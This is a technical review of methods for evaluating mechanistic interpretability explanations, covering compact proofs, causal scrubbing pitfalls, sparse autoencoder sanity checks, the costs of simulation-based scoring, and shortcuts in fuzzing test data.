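Another way to penalize complexity is to measure how much computation it takes to prove something about the model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an interpretation to write a program that reads the model's weights and returns a guaranteed lower bound on its accuracy. A good interpretation should give a short proof and a bound close to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which sets out criteria for judging interpretations, treats the proof's length and the bound's closeness as tests of an explanation's simplicity and accuracy.

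Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one attention layer and no MLP. The interpretation is that the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

Running the model on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million, proves its accuracy without any interpretation. Like copying the activation, this gives the exact answer but no understanding. A shorter proof separates the model into its three computational paths and shows that checking sequences with at most three distinct numbers is enough. The shortest proofs use the whole interpretation. Gross and colleagues set anything a proof leaves unexplained to the values that would lower the model's accuracy most, which they call "pessimal ablation".

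| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Separate the three paths | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use the whole interpretation | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The gap between 70.2% and 99.9% results from simplifying the model. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantees tended to be tighter for models that matched the simplified description of attention more closely, so more accurate interpretations do seem to produce better guarantees. But the guarantee also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Without one algebraic trick for adding up worst cases, the last proof guarantees only 34.9% with about the same amount of computation.

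The worst-case assumption is a serious obstacle to using this method on larger models. Gross and colleagues approximated several weight matrices separately, each with a small error, and then assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless. Errors in real networks may mostly cancel for no reason that anyone can state briefly, in which case no short proof could rely on the cancellation. Gross and colleagues suggest that guarantees about typical cases might eventually replace worst-case ones.

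### Errors that cancel

Loss recovered is an average, so it can stay the same when an interpretation makes the model better on some inputs and worse on others. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* shows this by applying causal scrubbing, which swaps activations, to small programs whose workings are known.

In one example, the task is to add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always +1 or −1. The program adds all of them correctly and then adds 2 by mistake, so it is always wrong by 2. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores the last number. If so, swapping that number for the one from another list should make no difference. The four possible swaps are equally common:

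| Original last number | Replacement | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | | 2 | 2 |

The average error is unchanged, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Shuffling the answers gives an average error of 6, much higher than the program's, so the test isn't trivial.

This kind of cancellation can happen only if the model makes mistakes, because a perfect model can't improve on any input. Language models always have room to improve, since text isn't perfectly predictable. For example, if a reconstruction halves the probability of the right token in one place and doubles it in another, the two changes in loss cancel exactly.

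Taking the absolute change in loss on each input before averaging fixes this. In the adding example, the error changes by 2 on half of the swaps, so the average absolute change is 1 instead of 0. For language models, KL divergence also works, since it is never negative.

People disagree about KL divergence in the comments on the post. One side argues that a researcher may only want to know why a model does well on average. Interference inside the model can add random noise to its output, and KL divergence penalises an explanation for leaving out that noise even if the noise has nothing to do with the model's success. The other side replies that a mechanism with no net effect on one set of texts may matter a great deal on another. This reply seems stronger if the aim is to explain everything the model does.

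Even perfect agreement on every test input would not fully establish how the model works. The hypothesis "this part sorts a list" would pass whether the model used quicksort or mergesort, two different sorting methods. Two mechanisms that agree on the test inputs can also behave differently on others, so *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* warns that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it". A hypothesis that specifies each intermediate step is compatible with fewer mechanisms.

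### Dictionaries with random parts

If a dictionary with random directions scored as well as a trained one, a high score would be weak evidence that training had found meaningful features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared the two on Gemma-2-2B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using SAEs with 73,728 features, about 160 of them active per token.

They trained three restricted versions of each SAE. The "frozen decoder" version keeps every feature's direction at its random starting value, so the only thing it learns is when to activate each feature. The "frozen encoder" version keeps the encoder's weights random and learns only the activation thresholds and the directions. In the "soft-frozen decoder" version, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

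The table gives results for one SAE design in a middle layer. Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single feature, where chance is 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing feature strengths can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its prediction of the language spoken in Paris.

| Version | Variance explained | Concept detection | Causal editing |
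|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues also spliced the reconstructions into the model. The soft-frozen version nearly matched and sometimes beat standard, fully trained SAEs on loss and KL divergence. The researchers describe the damage from the two fully frozen versions as "modest degradation" compared with trained SAEs. Written descriptions of the soft-frozen features were almost as accurate as those of trained features (0.88 against 0.90).

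They conclude that current metrics can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. That seems right, but the comparison is weaker evidence against SAEs than it first looks. The paper's headline figures use whichever restricted version did best on each measure, but no single version matched the trained SAE on all of them. The fully frozen versions left about three times as much variance unexplained as the trained SAE.

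The soft-frozen directions are also less random than the name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen feature can therefore move much closer to a useful direction than chance would put it, and its encoder is also free to learn. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31. At that setting, variance explained fell to 0.691, but concept detection fell only to 0.637 and causal editing only to 0.681.

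A frozen dictionary could be a better 0% point for loss recovered than an ablation. If a frozen dictionary recovered 95% of the loss and a trained one 98%, learning the directions would have recovered three-fifths of what the frozen one missed. The usual score of 98% would include the 95% that a dictionary can recover with random directions and a good encoder.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations, where the true features are known. These features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE was given the correct dictionary size and sparsity, which nobody knows for a real model. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true features. One of those designs had only three features with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to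 a true feature. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of the true features.

When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the true features, while the others found only 7% to 9%, chiefly the most common ones. The artificial features were active independently of one another, unlike real ones, and TopK's advantage didn't carry over to Gemma. But the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its directions are wrong.

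### Similar scores from different features

If a good score can come from many different dictionaries, training again may produce different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* tests this by comparing SAEs trained on activations from 5 million, 25 million and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. It pairs every feature in each smaller-data SAE with a feature in the 500-million-token SAE. A pair counts as the same feature only if matching by encoder and matching by decoder both produce it, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in each case.

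For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2.2% of features passed at 5 million tokens, although loss recovered was already 0.979 or 0.985, depending on sparsity. The reference SAEs scored 0.987 and 0.992. These small differences in score mean that the 5-million-token SAEs left 60% to 90% more of the loss unrecovered than the reference SAEs did.

The result at 50 million tokens is stronger evidence that a high loss score does not show that the features explain the model. Loss recovered was 0.985 and 0.990, so the SAEs did only 15% to 25% more damage than the reference SAEs, but just 28.9% of features passed, compared with 47.3% for a standard SAE.

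A cosine similarity of 0.7 is a demanding standard, and many of the pairs that fell short of it still had something in common. Even at 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for two-thirds of the features. But matched features could still differ in meaning. In one pair with middling similarity, a feature described as medical words was matched with one described as mathematical expressions and code.

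*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* cites earlier work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs learned substantially different features from different random starting points, even when trained on the same data. It also cites a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that the features that vary between runs carry little of the information needed for reconstruction, and that groups of them span similar regions of activation space in each run.

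This is a reasonable defence of the dictionary as a whole, but it doesn't help much with claims about individual features. Suppose a researcher finds a "deception" feature in one dictionary, and it disappears when the SAE is retrained. The loss score doesn't show whether the model represents deception that way, and checking whether the feature comes back is a separate test.

### Disagreements between measures

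SAEBench, a suite of tests that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues published in 2025, scores SAEs on loss recovered and several other measures. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* uses the suite, and its results show how far these scores can diverge. The table compares two standard SAEs, each with about 65,000 features and trained on 500 million tokens. They differ in how strongly training penalised feature activity. Higher is better in every row except the first.

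| Measure | Weakest penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Active features per token | 1,924 | 107 |
| Loss recovered | 0.997 | 0.979 |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 0.689 | 0.844 |
| Freedom from absorption | 0.788 | 0.482 |
| Causal editing | 0.683 | 0.573 |

The SAE with the better loss score has worse feature descriptions, probably because it uses so many features at once. But the sparser SAE does worse at causal editing and has more absorption, which happens when a concept's main feature fails to represent it on some inputs because other features have partly taken it over. For example, if a feature labelled "words starting with S" stayed inactive on "snake" because the "snake" feature already represented the first letter, the label would be misleading.

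Loss recovered can disagree with other measures of feature quality even when SAEs are equally sparse. With about 80 active features per token, increasing one design's dictionary from about 16,000 to 65,000 features raised loss recovered from 0.987 to 0.990, but lowered the score for avoiding absorption from 0.907 to 0.750 and the score for concept detection from 0.765 to 0.731. Someone choosing by loss score would pick the larger dictionary, even if they wanted features that reliably mark a concept.

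The choice of training data can also move the measures in opposite directions. When the researchers trained SAEs on deliberately varied activations instead of a random sample, written descriptions were more accurate in 79% of comparisons, but loss recovered was lower. Some of this may again be due to sparsity, since in one comparison the SAE trained on varied data had 51 active features per token and the other SAE had 80.

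### Fine-tuning the model around its SAE

One can also raise the score by changing the model rather than the SAE. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) inserted a trained SAE into a model and, keeping the SAE fixed, fine-tuned the model with small additions to its weights. This removed 30% to 55% of the loss that the SAE added. For example, if a model's loss were 2.00 nats on its own, 2.10 with the SAE and 3.00 after ablation, the SAE would recover 90% of the loss. Fine-tuning would lower the loss with the SAE to between 2.045 and 2.07, and raise the score to between 93% and 95.5%.

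Fine-tuning doesn't change the dictionary, so the higher score can't mean that the dictionary captures more of the original model. Fine-tuning adapts the model's weights to use what the SAE preserves and to make up for some of what it loses. The features now give a better account of the fine-tuned model with the SAE built in, which is a different model from the original.

The altered model may be worth having if people use it in place of the original. Everything that passes through the layer is then a sum of dictionary features, with no error term that could contain unexplained computation. The later layers still need explaining, and users have to accept the remaining loss. If people keep using the original model, they need evidence that the altered one works the same way. Measuring the KL divergence between the two models' outputs would be a start, although models can produce similar outputs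 by different means.

Fine-tuning also makes controls more important. With enough training, the later layers could probably learn to use the output of a frozen random dictionary quite well, so a fair comparison would include a model fine-tuned in the same way with a random dictionary. It would also include the original model fine-tuned on the same text without an SAE, since some of the gain could come from training on that text.

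### What a low score can refute

Loss recovered is more useful for refuting claims than for proving them. In a comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one of causal scrubbing's developers describes the method as a way to derive a strong prediction from a hypothesis. A false hypothesis can lead to a true prediction, so passing the test doesn't prove the hypothesis. Failing counts against it, although the developer is unsure how to treat a middling score.

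The same reasoning applies to a dictionary. If its features include everything the later layers use, splicing in the reconstruction will leave the model's output unchanged. A half-nat rise in loss shows that they don't, whatever percentage that works out to. The features could still be real but incomplete. A dictionary that lacked thousands of rare features would fail the test even if every feature it had was correct.

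Evidence for the weaker claim has to come from elsewhere. The best available evidence probably comes from ablation, where researchers predict what removing a feature will do and then remove it. Removing the Arabic feature made the model worse at Arabic script, as expected from the feature's label. Marks and colleagues' classifier relied much less on gender after they removed the features that a person had judged irrelevant to profession. In either case, a wrong label would probably have led to a wrong prediction.

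The good causal-editing scores of partly random dictionaries do not necessarily undermine this evidence, because that test trains a mask to choose which features to change and can combine many features until the edit works. Testing a single feature that somebody has already labelled involves no such selection. Ablating features from a frozen dictionary in the same way would show how often a random direction passes.

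Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on a scale, from saying that a feature is present in the activations to explaining the network's computation. Claims near the top require intervening on the feature itself. A high loss-recovered score seems to support a claim in the middle, that the reconstruction can substitute for the activation. Successful ablations support stronger claims, but only about the features tested. Ablating 100 features would test 2.4% of a dictionary of 4,096, and researchers tend to choose features whose labels already look convincing.

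## What explanation-based scoring costs and how the cost can be cut

Computing loss recovered takes three runs of the model per text, however many features the dictionary has. Scoring the written explanations requires a language model to make a separate prediction for every feature on every token. This is probably the main reason researchers have rarely tried explanation substitution and mostly score explanations with tests that need less compute and don't involve the model's loss.

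### The price of a prediction

The cost of simulating a whole layer is

cost = number of features × number of tokens × price per prediction

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues estimated that simulating 100,000 features on one 4,096-token text would cost $12,500 to $25,000. That is 409.6 million predictions at about $30 to $61 per million. The estimate covers one output token per prediction but excludes the cost of reading the prompt, which has to contain the explanation and the text.

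A simulator's input tokens can cost more than its output tokens. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 contexts each. Each context has 32 tokens, which makes 320 million predictions. A simulator that works through the tokens one at a time uses about 155 input tokens and 15 output tokens per prediction. The estimated total was $219,100 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator and $18,700 with Llama 70B, an open model. About nine-tenths of the input repeats between requests, so caching it could lower both figures.

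Prices have since fallen. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) used Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of generating text. Chen reports that Jev's price in October 2026 was $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. Each prediction took about 69 input tokens on a two-point scale and 165 on a ten-point scale.

| Simulator | Price per million predictions | 100,000 features on 4,096 tokens |
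|---|---|---|
| 2023 estimate, output only | $30 to $61 | $12,500 to $25,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one token at a time | $685 | $280,000 |
| Llama 70B, one token at a time | $58 | $24,000 |
| Jev, ten-point scale | $6.94 | $2,800 |
| Jev, two-point scale | $2.91 | $1,200 |

Except in the first row, these prices include reading the prompt but apply only to short contexts. A researcher would have to cut the 4,096-token text into shorter windows, which would make predictions less accurate for any feature that depends on distant text.

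A single text is also a very small test. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* used 327 million predictions to cover one token from each of 10,000 texts, for one layer of a model with 160 million parameters. The same number of predictions would cost between about $950 and $2,300 with Jev. Measuring loss recovered on the same texts would take 30,000 runs of the 160-million-parameter model. The paper's simulation took about 11,000 times as many runs, each of a model 50 times the size, so it needed very roughly half a million times as much computation.

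Writing the explanations costs little by comparison. Paulo and colleagues put it at $200 for a million features.

### Removing features singly and in combination

Ablation needs no simulator, but it can take many runs of the model. Computing a recovery score for every feature on one text takes one ordinary run plus two per feature. For a dictionary of 4,096 features, that is 8,193 runs, though the removal run can be skipped for any feature that is inactive throughout the text.

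Removing every pair would take another 8.4 million runs, and removing every combination would take 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ runs, a number with 1,234 digits. Even 50 features active on a single token have 1,225 pairs and about 10¹⁵ combinations, so researchers have to estimate Shapley values by sampling.

Scoring features individually lets a researcher score a sample of them instead of the whole dictionary, but it doesn't reduce the number of predictions each explanation needs.

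### Rare features and heavy tails

Most of the cost comes from the size of the sample. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B with dictionaries of 131,000 features. In the average layer, 30% of the features were active fewer than 200 times and 15% were never active. These shares fell to 15% and 1% on text closer to the dictionaries' training data, but many features were still rarely active.

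A feature that is active 200 times in 10 million tokens is active once in every 50,000 tokens on average. A 4,096-token text has about an 8% chance of activating it, and observing ten activations would take around 500,000 tokens. Simulating 100,000 features on that much text would take 50 billion predictions, which would cost about $146,000 at Jev's lower price.

Measuring the false-alarm rate also takes large samples. EleutherAI estimated that a usable simulator might need a specificity of 99.99%, or at most one false alarm per 10,000 inactive tokens. If a simulator makes no false alarms on n inactive tokens, one can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. Establishing 99.99% specificity for one explanation therefore takes about 30,000 inactive tokens with no false alarms, and doing so for 100,000 explanations takes about 3 billion predictions. Estimating the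 average over all features takes far fewer predictions, but it wouldn't identify the bad explanations.

The loss also has a heavy tail, so a few texts account for much of the total change. Suppose that substituting predictions raises the loss by 0.05 nats on 99% of texts and by 10 nats on the remaining 1%. The average rise is 0.15 nats, and two-thirds of it comes from that 1%. A sample of 100 texts has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and the estimated rise would then be a third of the true value. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the average rise would take about 4,400 texts.

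*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* reports medians for this reason. A median is much more stable, but in this example it would be 0.05 nats however many texts one tested and would miss most of the damage. The study's error bars come from bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the measured texts and recomputes the median. Bootstrapping can't reveal bad cases that the original sample missed.

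Loss recovered has the same tails, but it is cheap enough to run on millions of tokens.

### Fewer or cheaper predictions

The easiest way to cut the cost is to simulate all the tokens of a text in one pass. The prompt lists the tokens with "unknown" beside each one, and researchers read the probabilities the simulator assigns to the numbers 0 to 10 in each of those places. The expected value is the prediction for that token, so the simulator doesn't have to generate an answer. Paulo and colleagues estimate that this cuts the cost with Llama 70B from $18,700 to $3,600, or about $11 per million predictions.

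The simulator can't use its earlier predictions this way, because they all appear as "unknown". The method also requires log-probabilities for the prompt tokens, which the providers of the best closed models don't offer. Chen ran it with Llama-3.1-8B on 11,590 short sequences, which took a little over two hours on one graphics processor. Average use of the processor was under 5%, because the software spent most of its time handling probabilities outside it, so better software could probably make the method much faster.

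Another saving is to predict only one token per text, as EleutherAI did. Ten thousand tokens from 10,000 texts cover far more subjects than the same number from three long documents. But the simulator then reads a whole text to make one prediction, and the test misses any harm caused when errors on neighbouring tokens combine through attention. Averages over single tokens from different texts are also noisy. The unaltered model's loss on these texts was 3.19 ± 0.09 nats.

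Researchers can also replace only some of the features. Replacing a tenth of them takes a tenth as many predictions, but the rest keep their exact strengths, which may hide mistakes, as with scoring neurons one at a time. Picking the features with the best explanations makes the dictionary look better than it is. Picking at random is fairer, but most of the predictions are then for features that barely affect the loss.

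Sampling by importance would avoid much of that waste. One could estimate each feature's importance from gradients, draw features with probability proportional to the estimate, and correct for the uneven draw:

estimated total = (1/m) Σ r_i / p_i

Here m is the number of draws, r_i is the part of feature i's contribution that its explanation recovers, and p_i is the probability of picking feature i on each draw. The estimate is right on average if every feature that contributes has some chance of being picked. It can be very noisy if the gradient-based estimate of a feature's importance is far too low, because a small p_i gives that feature a huge weight. The total also has the problem that individual contributions don't add up to the joint one. A feature's importance doesn't measure the harm from false alarms, which a rarely used feature can cause as easily as a common one.

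The same method works for tokens. Bricken and colleagues scored each explanation on only 540 tokens, in 60 snippets of nine. They drew half of the snippets from across the feature's range of activation and reweighted the results to correct for this oversampling. If active tokens make up 0.1% of ordinary text but half of a sample, each active token gets a weight of 0.002 and each inactive one a weight of about 2. One false alarm then counts as much as a thousand active tokens, so oversampling helps measure sensitivity but leaves the false-alarm rate uncertain.

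Screening features with an embedding model before running the simulator could save more compute. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a vector, and it needs to process each explanation and each passage only once. Comparing the vectors takes very little compute, so the compute for this stage grows with features plus passages instead of features times passages. If the simulator then handled only the best-matching 1% of features, the largest part of the compute would fall a hundredfold. But every active feature that the screen removes counts as a miss. In EleutherAI's Gemma test, a full simulator ranked the average active feature below 18% of the inactive ones, so a screen that did no better would remove most of the active features. The screen would also have to rely on the explanations alone, because a shortlist based on real activations would reveal most of what the simulator is supposed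 to predict.

Finally, a small model trained for the task can replace a large general one. Chen cites a 2024 Transluce report on fine-tuning both explainers and simulators. Chen also trained a scorer with 22.7 million parameters, about 350 times fewer than Llama-3.1-8B, that reads an explanation and a snippet once and predicts whether the feature is active on each token. Such a model may learn where active tokens usually appear in the training data and make little use of the explanation.

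### Detection, fuzzing and surprisal

Researchers can avoid simulation by giving the language model an easier task. A sparse feature is inactive on nearly every token, so Paulo and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no prediction of whether it is active, combined with its average strength when active, would capture most of its variation. They therefore test whether an explanation helps a model tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't.

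In detection, the scorer reads the explanation and five short texts and decides whether each text activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer decides whether they fit the explanation. A scorer can pass the fuzzing test by recognising the right words without identifying the right contexts, while detection tests the contexts but not the exact tokens.

Surprisal scoring doesn't ask the scorer anything. It measures how much the explanation helps a language model to predict a text, compared with a stock phrase:

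information value = log p(text | explanation) − log p(text | "Various unrelated sentences")

A good explanation should help more with texts that activate the feature. The score is the AUC for telling activating texts from non-activating ones by their information value. Embedding scoring works the same way, but uses the similarity between the vectors of the explanation and the text.

The table gives the cost of each method for 100,000 features with 100 contexts each. The costs in the first three rows are for Llama 70B. The next column gives each method's rank correlation with simulation scores over 800 explanations, and the last gives its rank correlation with human ratings of 81 explanations.

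| Method | Cost | Agreement with simulation | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding similarity | $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | not stated | 0.15 | 0.34 |

Fuzzing is the closest substitute for simulation, and its scores agreed with human judgments slightly better than simulation's did. Detection agreed less with simulation, but that isn't necessarily a fault, since it tests something different and its scores matched human judgments about as well. Surprisal and embedding scores seem useful only for a rough first sort.

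Even fuzzing scores can differ greatly from simulation scores for a single feature. One explanation, about URLs with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing scorer only had to tell marked links from other marked text, while the simulator had to predict which parts of each link activate the feature.

These tests are also much easier than replacing a layer. They typically use equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, so an explanation with 95% specificity looks excellent, even though 95% is far too low for simulating a whole dictionary.

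The non-activating texts are also easy, because researchers usually draw them at random. Few random texts contain the word "stop", so the overly broad explanation of EleutherAI's "stop" feature would still score well. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking harder examples from features with similar directions, which would test whether an explanation can tell the feature apart from them.

### Shortcuts in the test data

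A scorer can do well on these tests without using the explanation. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their explanations. The runs covered 500 features of GPT-2 small. The language models used as scorers had an average balanced accuracy of 0.838, where balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating examples accepted and the share of other examples rejected. A rule that accepts an example whenever its middle token is marked got 0.979 without using the explanation or the text.

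The rule works because the software cuts each activating example to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so the middle token almost always has a mark. The other examples have marks in fixed places that are almost never the middle. Counting the marks works nearly as well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.969, because activating examples have 1.9 marks on average and the others 3.6.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the scoring software's code and had to infer which version had been used. If the marks on non-activating examples were in random places instead, the middle-token rule would score 0.880, which isn't clearly better than the language models. The counting rule doesn't depend on where the marks are.

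Other test sets have similar flaws. The current version of EleutherAI's scoring library marks the same position in every non-activating example, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978. OpenAI's neuron data lists each neuron's five most activating passages first. A rule that predicts activity on every token of those five passages had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

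The existence of these shortcuts doesn't show that the language models used them. GPT-4 never saw the order of the passages. Fuzzing scorers saw the marks, but they were mostly right in the few cases where the middle-token rule was wrong. Three scorers each accepted 9 or 10 of 11 such activating examples and rejected all 5 such non-activating ones. But their accuracy tended to be higher on features where counting the marks worked well, so they may have used the count.

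Chen tested whether the flaws change which explanations look best by having Jev simulate 49 features on Neuronpedia's snippets and on 64-token windows cut at random points. The average correlation fell from 0.478 on the snippets to 0.331 on the random windows, although the two sets also differ in length and in their mix of examples. The features' ranking stayed fairly similar (rank correlation 0.73). When Jev was given another feature's explanation, its score on the random windows fell to 0.013, so it was clearly using the explanations.

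Jev's results are decent evidence that a cheap scorer can work. On 400 of OpenAI's neurons, its average correlation was 0.197, somewhat above GPT-4's 0.160. But most of the gain came from distinguishing active passages from inactive ones, and the gain disappeared when the scores used rank correlation.

The small trained scorer did worse, although its correlation on Neuronpedia's snippets was 0.526 for 100 features it hadn't seen in training, higher than Jev had on its smaller set. The same model trained with every explanation left blank scored 0.438, 83% as much. On the random windows, the version trained with explanations fell to 0.193.

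A simpler control would have hidden the problem. When Chen gave blank explanations to the version trained with real ones, it kept only 12% of its score. Its predictions may have broken down because a blank is unlike anything in its training data, but the drop makes it look as though the version depended heavily on the explanations. Anyone who trains a simulator should therefore also train one without explanations and report both scores.

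For scorers in general, Chen recommends reporting the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation, cutting examples at random points, and giving non-activating examples the same pattern of marks as activating ones. If the patterns match, no rule based on the marks alone can beat chance. Chen proves this but hasn't yet built a test set with matching patterns.

### Comparing scores with expert judgement

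Even without these flaws, a feature could score well yet have no consistent meaning. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, compared automatic scores with the judgement of three interpretability researchers. They took a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 2 9B, had three language models explain each feature, and scored every explanation by fuzzing, detection and embedding similarity. Each feature then went into one of five categories, including "Well-Explained" and "Noisy Activation", which covers features whose activating examples share no pattern.

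Sorting by the scores alone put 58% of the noisy features in "Well-Explained" and correctly identified only 10% of them, while the researchers correctly identified 67% to 87%. Sorting by score worked better for features that really were well explained, identifying 84% of them compared with the researchers' 55% to 75%. Its errors were mostly from accepting too many features, so a stricter cut-off would presumably let fewer noisy features through but reject more good ones.

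The scores had an average F1 of 0.36 across all five categories, weighted equally. Individual researchers reached 0.37 to 0.41, and their pooled labels reached 0.62. The individual figures are low mainly because each researcher labelled about a hundred features or fewer and a classifier extended those labels to the rest. The researchers' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29.

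The comparison's reference standard is weak because one of the study's researchers, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, decided the correct category for 233 features using the same evidence as the experts. The system had also steered the experts towards ambiguous features, which may make every method look worse than it would on a random sample. Still, two of the experts largely ignored the scores, and the third checked them but never changed a decision because of them.

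Expert review is expensive. At the study's rate of $70 an hour, the researchers' labelling time cost about $1.50 per finished feature, so one opinion on each of the 16,384 features would cost around $25,000. Fuzzing and detection together would cost about $200 at the Llama 70B prices. Since the classifier couldn't extend the experts' labels reliably, the most practical use of expert time is probably to check a random sample of high-scoring features and estimate how many are noisy.
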